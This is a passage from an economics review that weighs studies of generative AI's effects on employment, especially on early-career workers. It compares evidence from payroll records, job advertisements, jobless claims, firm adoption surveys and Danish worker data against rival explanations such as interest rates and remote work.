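*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) covers nearly all US employers and finds a much more positive result. It compares the same industry in different states. The oil industry, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers in Texas than in Oklahoma, so AI can do more of its work in one state than in the other. The method removes the effects of anything that influenced a whole industry nationwide in a given year, such as the oil price, or a whole state.

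Researchers find that output is 7 percent higher where exposure to AI is one standard deviation higher. Employment is 4 percent higher where AI needs a person to work with it, but they find no significant effect on employment where AI can do tasks alone. These results fit the elasticity calculation at the beginning if AI lowered costs and customers bought much more as a result.

Workers received a modest part of the gains. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston estimate that output rose roughly 10 percent by 2024 and total wages rose 4.8 percent. Wages make up about 60 percent of output, so each $10 added to an original $100 of output brought $2.88 in extra wages (60 × 0.048), or 29 cents per additional dollar. On these figures, labour's share of output would fall from 60 to about 57 percent, less than the five-percentage-point drop they report.

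The gains began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. The paper attributes them to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Jasper, which writes marketing copy. Few firms can have used these tools heavily enough that year to raise the output of whole industries. A pandemic boom in office and computer work is at least as plausible an explanation, and the ADP data show such a boom among young workers. The method accounts for the boom only if it affected an industry equally in every state. A Texas oil company with many programmers could have benefited more from the boom than one in Oklahoma, without AI being the reason.

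Later data don't show the gains that Johnston and Makridis found. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares 72 industries nationwide from late 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew 0.85 percent less where exposure was one standard deviation higher, with a confidence interval from about −2.8 to +1.1 percent. That range includes zero but excludes a 4 percent gain. The comparison doesn't refute the earlier gains, because it starts after they began and uses differences between industries, not between states. But if AI had caused those gains, they should have continued as the tools improved.

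Employment in exposed industries can rise even while beginners face a shortage of jobs. For example, an exposed industry might have 1,000 workers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25. If employment falls by 12 percent among the young workers and rises by 6 percent among everyone else, the industry loses 12 young workers and gains 54 older ones, so total employment rises by 4.2 percent. Johnston and Makridis would record that overall growth, while Tucker would record the sharp decline among young workers. Johnston accepts something close to this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, describing AI as possibly good for the country and very bad for people starting their careers.

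The studies also cover different firms and years. Johnston and Makridis's data include businesses that opened after 2021, but end in 2024, before AI agents were in common use. Makridis and Johnston suggest that new firms are creating jobs that studies of established employers miss. Their evidence is indirect. Employment gains are concentrated in states where workers changed jobs often before the pandemic, and are effectively zero in states with low turnover. If they are right, AI's effect on jobs depends on business dynamism. But states with high turnover differ in other ways, such as population growth, and the comparison doesn't count the jobs that new firms created.

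The Census records that Tucker used cover new firms as well as old ones, and they show that employment of people in their early twenties fell in exposed industries. Startups in those industries therefore didn't hire enough young people to offset the loss. New firms could still have offset it by hiring young people in less exposed industries, where Meng and Chen found that young people's employment rose by about 8 percent.

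## Job advertisements, résumés and jobless claims

Payroll records show how many people hold jobs exposed to generative AI, but that number lags demand because it falls only as workers leave and employers don't replace them. Employers post fewer job advertisements as soon as they want fewer workers, so advertisements are better evidence on whether demand for exposed work fell because of generative AI or had already begun to fall when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

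### Demand turned before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed more than 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, which the data company Lightcast had collected from the web. They sorted occupations into fifths using the same exposure score as the ADP study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply over the rest of that year.

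Employment followed later. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the ADP study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened. Yet OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security assurances for companies, until August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI to produce goods or services.

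Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found much the same in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026). They also used Lightcast data but measured exposure with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall relative to those for other occupations before 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI had been gradually displacing these workers, the gap should have kept widening as the tools improved.

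The risk of claiming unemployment benefits began to rise in AI-exposed occupations at about the same time. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses US unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. It divides the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed, for each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, to estimate roughly how likely workers are to be on benefits. Workers in exposed groups are normally 20 to 80 percent less likely to claim than workers in less exposed ones. This advantage shrank from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

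Claims were unusually low in early 2022, so part of that rise was a return to roughly their pre-pandemic level. Claims data also exclude most new graduates, who haven't worked long enough to qualify. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented among people starting the most exposed jobs, compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same stage, but the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, so the job market seems to have worsened for graduates generally.

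Frank and colleagues also used the LinkedIn profiles to test whether AI has made graduates' skills less valuable. They matched the profiles to three million university syllabi and found that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed tasks had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT's release. One would expect longer searches if employers no longer wanted those skills. But the newest syllabi date from 2017, and students who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

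### Interest rates

Advertisements for jobs exposed to AI peaked just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms hire less. But higher rates can explain why advertisements fell further for exposed jobs than for others only if they reduced hiring for exposed jobs more.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the jobs most exposed to AI are concentrated in sectors that are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They add that advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the reason. This shows that exposed jobs are vulnerable to shocks, but not that they are vulnerable to higher interest rates,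 because the shock was a pandemic and the Federal Reserve cut rates during it.

Frank and colleagues tested the link with a regression that lets the effect of exposure on jobless claims vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The difference in claims between more and less exposed groups narrowed as the rate rose, and a rate of 5 percent would account for most of the narrowing. Once the regression included this link, adding a separate effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release explained less than 0.1 percent more of the variation. When the link was left out, the release appeared to have a large effect.

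In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to the interest-rate argument. Using another team's estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes, they found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less rate-sensitive than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI. They also split occupations at the median rate sensitivity and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen more than average in both halves.

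An article in ProMarket reports that job advertisements in Sweden began falling in April 2022, immediately after the central bank's first rate rise, at every level of AI exposure. They fell about 12 percent more in highly exposed occupations, and the estimate of any further decline after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The timing suggests that higher rates started the fall, but they don't explain why exposed occupations fared worse, because exposure was unrelated to how sensitive an occupation was to interest rates.

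The American results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams ran different tests. Frank and colleagues show that claims by exposed workers tracked interest rates over time. But other changes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, happened over the same period, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead examine which occupations interest rates normally affect, which is closer to the question in dispute. As noted earlier, though, their measure of sensitivity to rates may describe office work badly. In the New York Fed's data, the gap began to open before 2022, too early for either the rate rises or ChatGPT to have started it.

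Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of their critics' case about timing. When they compared occupations within the same firm, the decline in young people's employment became significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. A decline starting in 2024 is much more consistent with AI as the cause than one starting in 2022. But the evidence for the later date depends on the within-firm comparison, which proved less robust when they revised their data later in 2026.

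### Remote work

Most jobs that AI could help with are also jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, while electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that considers only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

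Remote work could plausibly reduce the hiring of beginners. A firm accepts low output from a new junior because it expects the junior to learn. If experienced staff work from home, supervising juniors takes more of their time and juniors learn more slowly, so hiring a junior is a worse investment. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers received 18.3 percent more feedback when they sat near their teammates.

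Lambert and Schindler tested the idea with 243 million new hires, mainly from LinkedIn, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They first estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately, then together in one regression. The table gives the change in the junior share of hires from 2023 onwards, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure.

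| Comparison | Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states or regions | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Broad occupations within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Broad occupations within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

AI looks nearly as harmful to junior hiring as remote work does when each is considered separately. When the two are considered together, the remote-work estimates shrink by about a sixth and the AI estimates by about 70 percent, and the AI estimate for job advertisements changes sign.

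Exposure to remote work is only a proxy for working remotely, so Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had offered remote work in their 2021–22 advertisements with firms that had a similar mix of exposed jobs but had not offered it. The firms that had offered remote work went on to reduce their junior share by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than the others.

Two other studies suggest that remote work, rather than AI, may explain some of the harm to junior workers. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that advertisements for junior jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell considerably more than those for senior jobs. But the gap opened in 2021–22, and exposure to remote work accounted for the part of it that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote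 work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

One objection is that remote work is better measured than AI. The remote-work score comes from what employers offered in their advertisements, while the AI score comes from ratings of what the technology might be able to do. When two closely related variables enter the same regression, it can attribute the effect of the worse-measured one to the other. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that, even when the AI score contained as much noise as signal, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8 percent of runs.

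Their simulation assumed that the errors in the AI score were random. If firms with remote staff were also quicker to adopt AI, the errors would be systematic, and the remote-work score would partly measure AI use. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into routine digital tasks that machines could then take over. If so, remote work and AI would be stages of one process, and a regression that treats them as competing explanations would be misleading.

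The timing also fits the remote-work explanation poorly. Office workers went home in spring 2020, but Lambert and Schindler find that the junior share of hires turned down only in late 2022. They suggest that employers changed their hiring once emergency arrangements had become permanent. That is plausible, but supporters of the AI explanation could invoke a similar delay. The same regression also gave the opposite result on ADP's payroll data.

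### Earlier recessions and the most recent data

New workers suffer in any weak job market, so the recent pattern may not have a cause specific to this decade. As described earlier, Meng and Chen found that young workers in the industries now considered exposed to AI had similar relative losses around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions.

They also checked how often such a loss occurs without a recession, using 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019. The middle 95 percent of results ranged from a relative loss of 8.4 log points to a gain of 8.3, so the recent loss of about 18 is roughly twice the largest loss in that range. Losses this large have happened without AI, but normally only during a recession.

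The effects of a temporary slump should also fade, but these losses have grown. In Meng and Chen's figures from the household survey, young workers' relative shortfall in exposed occupations averaged about 2 percent from November 2022 to June 2025, then about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. In the government's industry records, the shortfall grew from about 7 percent in the period to mid-2025 to about 14 percent in the second half of that year. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, so rates don't explain the later growth well unless they act with a long delay. Improvements in AI tools fit the timing better, although the household figure is fragile, as noted earlier.

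### Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI

The studies discussed so far infer AI's influence from the type of job. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) instead looked for firms that were deliberately adopting it. They used a language model to search almost 200 million US job advertisements for "GenAI integrator" roles, which involve building generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised at least one such role. These adopters made up 3.7 percent of firms in the sample but 16 percent of employment.

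Hosseini and Lichtinger then counted junior and senior employees using the online profiles of about 65 million workers. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell at adopters, and within six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. The trend in senior employment did not change. The result was about the same when they compared juniors with seniors inside each firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects a firm's whole workforce equally.

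Firms that adopted AI had mainly cut hiring. Fewer juniors left these firms than before, which rules out a wave of dismissals as the cause of the decline in junior employment. Junior employment fell about 7 percent more in highly exposed occupations than in others, and tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether interest rates explained the decline, and found that junior employment had not responded more strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy at adopters than at other firms.

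The decline began suspiciously early, within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. Frank and colleagues cast doubt on this, citing an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more office work but didn't change their hiring plans. Frank and colleagues also point out that junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data had begun to flatten relative to senior employment by mid-2022.

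A second version of the analysis is more persuasive because it measures time from the date each firm first advertised for an integrator. Junior employment at adopters did not differ significantly from that at other firms in the eight quarters before that date. It began to fall about two quarters after the date and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. A shock that hit every firm in 2022 wouldn't produce this pattern. But firms choose when to adopt, and a firm already planning to reorganise might hire an AI specialist and stop recruiting juniors as part of the same plan.

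If adopters employ 16 percent of juniors, as they do of all workers, a 9 percent fall at those firms would reduce junior employment nationally by about 1.4 percent. That estimate may be too high, because the gap between adopters and other firms also widens when people who would have joined an adopter find work elsewhere. On the other hand, staff at many firms counted as non-adopters use AI even though their employer has never advertised for a specialist, which would make the measured gap too small.

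Evidence from the United Kingdom is similar but less direct. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the British research compares both occupations and firms. Lambert and Schindler report that in this research, firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. Because the research relies on exposure, remote work could explain the reductions here too. But in Lambert and Schindler's own regional analysis of hiring, the United Kingdom was the only country where AI exposure still predicted a significant decline after they accounted for remote work.

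*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that British job advertisements were 5.5 percent lower in the second quarter of 2025 than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. Factors other than generative AI that weakened hiring after 2022 could account for part of the difference.

### Changes in the work that employers advertise

Firms can respond to AI by changing what jobs involve as well as by cutting them. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang used language models to identify the tasks in a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and to assess whether AI could do those tasks or speed them up. Average exposure to AI, measured this way, rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

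To see why average exposure fell, they separated changes in which jobs firms advertise from changes in what those jobs involve. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, analysts make up 40 percent of advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 0.5, so the average is 0.32. The shift from analysts to nurses alone would have lowered the average by 0.04, and the change in analysts' tasks alone would have lowered it by 0.05. Those effects add up to 0.01 more than the actual fall of 0.08. The difference is an interaction, which arises because the drop in analysts' exposure applies to a smaller share of advertisements.

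In the real data, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline in average exposure since the third quarter of 2023, redesign of jobs for 39.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for the rest. For senior jobs, the mix accounted for 71 percent. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so beginners may face different work as well as fewer openings. The mix and redesign effects both turned negative around the third quarter of 2023, when AI products for companies were arriving. This timing fits an AI explanation better than the timing of the peak in exposed advertisements does, but a shift away from office jobs for any other reason would also lower average exposure.

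### Layoffs in California

If AI is leading firms to dismiss experienced staff, more people from occupations exposed to it should be claiming unemployment benefits. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the exposure of each person's last occupation. It finds no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant.

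Jobless claims rose after ChatGPT's release among graduates from occupations highly exposed to AI and remained elevated, while claims from workers in occupations with little exposure hardly changed. Claims also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in the information and professional services industries. Hyman and colleagues caution that technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring at the time, but they find increases that lasted into 2025 and 2026 hard to explain without AI. Frank and colleagues also list California among the few states where claims from computing workers rose after ChatGPT's release.

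The latest jobless claims don't show the problem spreading. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports about 49,800 new claims a month from occupations highly exposed to AI in October 2026, 1.3 percent fewer than a month earlier. But benefits are capped at $450 a week and people who quickly find another job often don't apply, so the count is incomplete. It also misses graduates who never found a first job, the group for whom the other evidence is most worrying.

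### What advertisements and online profiles miss

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. Some employers advertise positions they never fill, and one advertisement can lead to twenty hires. A drop in advertisements may mean firms are hiring fewer people, or only that they have stopped advertising vacancies they had little intention of filling. Employers may never advertise jobs that people find through friends or former employers.

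Online profiles cover office workers better than manual workers, and they are least complete for recent graduates. For example, in Frank and colleagues' data, graduates of 2023 and 2024 whose first jobs were highly exposed to AI seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of earlier years. But the data ended in December 2024, so the newest classes had been observed for less time. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the 2023 reversal disappeared.

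Researchers also disagree about what makes a job "junior". Iscenko and Curto Millet, like the New York Fed economists, used Lightcast's categories and found that junior and senior advertisements in exposed occupations fell in parallel. Lambert and Schindler counted advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience and found that their share fell more in exposed occupations. Many advertisements don't mention experience, so Lambert and Schindler had to adjust statistically for the missing data. The different definitions may explain why the results conflict.

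AI may also be changing recruitment. Applicants can use it to send hundreds of applications, and an employer that receives too many may advertise less and rely on referrals. The number of advertisements would then fall even if hiring did not. Employers can also use AI to write advertisements, which may change the tasks listed without changing the work. This is a particular problem for Wang, Wei and Wang, who measure job redesign from the wording of advertisements.

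### Which explanations survive

Advertisements for work exposed to AI had begun to fall, and jobless claims to rise, months before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the release can't have set off the fall in demand. Any study that attributes every change after that date to AI will therefore exaggerate AI's effect.

Interest rates remain a good explanation for the general slowdown in hiring, but they don't explain why jobs exposed to AI fared worse, at least on the available measures of sensitivity to interest rates. Frank and colleagues mention another possible cause, a 2022 US tax change that made research staff, including software developers, more expensive to employ. The change may have hurt programmers, but it can't explain weak hiring in customer service or office administration.

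Remote work is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring, although the payroll data contradict it. AI remains plausible as an additional cause, but it probably became important only around 2024. The best evidence for AI's role is that junior hiring fell at individual firms after they adopted it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much each firm uses both AI and remote work, but Lambert and Schindler could find no measure of actual AI adoption as broad as their remote-work data.

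## Firms and workplaces that adopted AI

Two accountancy firms with the same mix of staff get the same AI exposure score, even if one has given everyone a chatbot and the other has banned chatbots. This makes it hard for studies based on exposure to separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affects accountants, such as remote work. Comparing the two firms directly removes the influence of anything that affects both equally. Such pairs are common. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that Danish employers of the same occupation differed widely in whether they encouraged staff to use chatbots, and that observable characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation.

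Surveys disagree about how many firms have adopted AI, and comparing adopters with other firms may not isolate AI's effect. Firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may already have been growing faster. Adopters may also take customers or staff from the firms they are compared with.

### How many firms use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of US firms were using AI at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a US share of 78 percent, based on a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

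Part of the gap comes from weighting. The Census figure of 18 percent counts every firm equally, while Yotzov and colleagues weight American firms by employment. If one firm with 210 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, the adoption rate is 10 percent when firms count equally and 70 percent when they are weighted by employment. Weighted this way, the Census figure rises to 32 percent.

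The remaining gap probably reflects differences in what the surveys count as AI and who answers them. The Census question covers the previous two weeks. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, image processing and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with robots and no chatbot counts as an AI user. Across the four countries, only 41 percent of firms said they used language models to generate text. Executives may also know more about their firm's tools than the employee who fills in a Census form. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that a World Bank survey found US adoption of 42.7 percent, between the Census and executive figures.

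The Census series also changed in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the national figures since then.

| AI use by US firms | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census, producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
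| Census, producing goods or services | late 2025 | about 10% |
| Census, any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Census, any business function | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census, any function, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| World Bank survey | 2025–26 | 42.7% |
| Executive survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |

The jump from 10 to 17 percent mostly reflects a change in the survey question's wording, but the rise to 24.6 percent is growth measured with the same question. Another wording change may make later figures hard to compare with these. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the Bureau to ask firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

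A yes-or-no measure also does not distinguish light users from heavy ones. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives for a Federal Reserve project. They found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and consisted mostly of subscriptions.

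Errors in recording which firms use AI make its effects look smaller than they are. Suppose AI lowers employment by 6 percent at firms that use it, but one in five firms recorded as adopters doesn't use it and one in five recorded as non-adopters does. Average employment then falls by 4.8 percent in the first group and 1.2 percent in the second, a gap of only 3.6 percentage points.

### What firms report about their own headcount

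The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports the results.

| Effect of AI on employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These percentages probably refer to firms that use AI, because only about 5 percent of all firms did so in the first round, yet 5.4 percent reported a change. Large and small firms gave similar answers, and in every sector except information, at least 92 percent reported no change. But the figures are shares of firms, not jobs, so a firm that adds one job because of AI counts as much as a firm that cuts 500.

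Yotzov and colleagues also tried to measure the size of the effect. Executives chose among five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent, for both the past three years and the next three. To calculate averages, the researchers counted each change of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent and each smaller change as 2.5 percent.

| | Firms using AI | No effect on employment in past three years | Average effect in past three years |
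|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | +0.32% |

In a workforce of 160 million, the American average would come to about 144,000 jobs over three years. The executives expect a much larger effect over the next three years, predicting that AI will lower employment at their firms by 1.2 percent in the United States and 1.4 percent in the United Kingdom. German and Australian executives expect smaller effects, which brings the four-country average down to 0.7 percent. A 1.2 percent fall would be about 1.9 million American jobs, or 53,000 a month, which is around 3 percent of ordinary monthly layoffs.

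The averages depend heavily on the values assigned to the answers. Across the four countries, 18 percent of firms expect a small decrease, 8 percent expect a large one, and 63 percent expect no effect. If the remaining 11 percent all expected small increases, the average would be about −0.8 percent, close to the published figure. But if the firms expecting large decreases cut 15 percent of their jobs instead of the assigned 7.5 percent, the average would be about −1.4 percent.

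Executives expect AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and output per worker by 1.4 percent, so they expect to sell more with fewer people. In the calculation at the beginning, these figures imply an elasticity of demand of roughly 0.6, assuming firms pass the savings on to customers. British firms that expected AI to reduce employment expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

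Employees disagree with executives about how AI will affect employment at their firms. In December 2025, about 3,000 American employees answered the same questions as the executives, and on average they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years. Executives are better placed to know their firms' plans, and their one-year forecasts of total employment have closely matched later results. However, nobody can check their forecasts of AI's effect on employment in the same way.

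Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have so far changed more than the effects they report. The British forecast fell from −0.8 percent in early 2025 to −1.4 percent about nine months later. The Atlanta Fed (2026), which runs the American part of the survey, noted in May that executives had seen little effect on jobs. Orrell reports that in a later round, executives still put AI's net effect on employment over the past three years close to zero, although more than 40 percent of firms expected gains or losses ahead. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, because a decline of 1.2 percent spread evenly over three years would be only 0.2 percent after six months.

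The executives Baslandze and colleagues surveyed also expected small net declines in employment, but they expected some types of jobs to grow and others to shrink. Larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect growth in technical jobs. All these surveys leave out firms that have closed and firms that don't exist yet, and Yotzov and colleagues note that jobs at new firms could offset the losses that existing firms expect.

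### Danish workers and workplaces up to 2024

Executives can only estimate what their headcount would have been without AI. Instead of relying on such estimates, Humlum and Vestergaard link surveys of AI use to government records of pay and hours. An earlier version of their study circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, using a digital mailbox that reaches every Dane. About 25,000 responded each time, and those who answered in 2024 worked at 7,000 workplaces. All were in one of 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: software development, IT support, customer service, office work, accountancy, financial advice, human resources, law, marketing, journalism and teaching. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part. To check whether this skewed the results, Humlum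 and Vestergaard randomly varied the incentives for participating. People who needed more persuasion did not give noticeably different results.

By late 2024, 43 percent of these workers' employers encouraged chatbot use and only 6 percent prohibited it. Workers used chatbots much more where employers encouraged it. Among workers whose employer took no initiative, 41 percent had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent did so daily. When the employer combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, 93 percent had used one at work and 28 percent did so daily.

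Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had an effect close to zero on earnings. Users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than similar colleagues in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged them, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But this simple comparison is misleading, because monthly records show that both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings had changed since November 2022.

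Chatbot users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT launched. After adjusting for this difference, the estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction two years after the launch. Results were similar for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent reported that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

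Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total hours followed the same path in both groups, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2 percent. People employed before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours or leave their occupations more often if their employer later encouraged chatbot use. The rates at which these workplaces created and cut jobs did not change either.

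The study is good evidence against large effects by the end of 2024, but with a limit of 2 percent, it can't rule out small ones. American workers save an estimated 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours with AI, so even if an employer turned all of that saving into shorter hours or fewer jobs, the effect might not show up in the study. The difference between the workplaces is also smaller than the difference between using AI and not using it, because many people use chatbots without encouragement.

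#### Early-career jobs

Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But the share of early-career workers changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where the decline should have been steeper if AI adoption had caused it. The estimate rules out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point.

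Humlum and Vestergaard use this limit to work out how much of the national decline adoption could explain. If every encouraging workplace had lost the full 0.33 points, the share across all workplaces would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8 percent, so adoption could account for at most about a quarter of the decline.

A loss of 0.33 percentage points from a share of 8 percent would still mean losing about 4 percent of early-career jobs at those workplaces. The Danish data can't exclude a decline of that size, but they are hard to reconcile with the 9 percent fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters. The American firms had advertised for specialists to build AI into the business, which is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Differences between the countries,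 or in who counts as junior, may also contribute to the gap.

#### New tasks and changes of occupation

Employers in the study changed workers' tasks more than the number of workers. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology where the employer took the initiative, compared with about 8 percent where it did not. Some of the new work was producing drafts and ideas, but about 35 percent of the new tasks involved checking AI's output or compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. Teachers, for instance, had begun looking for homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

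These tasks help explain how workers can save time without working fewer hours. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure time. Not all of the new work is valuable. Checking homework for AI use may sustain demand for teachers, but it deals with a problem that the technology created.

In the official records, chatbot users differ clearly from non-users only in changes of occupation. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their most recent occupation, relative to non-users, by about 4 percent of a full-time job, which means that more of them had recently moved into it. The link was strongest in IT support and, to some extent, office work. It was absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of formal training. Users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid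 fields, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

Chatbots may have helped these people do jobs they lacked experience for. But people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to consult a chatbot, and Humlum and Vestergaard can't separate the two explanations. The 12 points also overstate what AI could have contributed, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation, and changing jobs often brings a raise anyway. Moving to occupations with higher typical pay accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points.

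### Danish firms up to late 2025

Denmark resembles the United States in that its workers took up chatbots at a similar rate and its employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily. The age of the data is a bigger problem for applying the Danish results in 2026, because Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into ordinary use.

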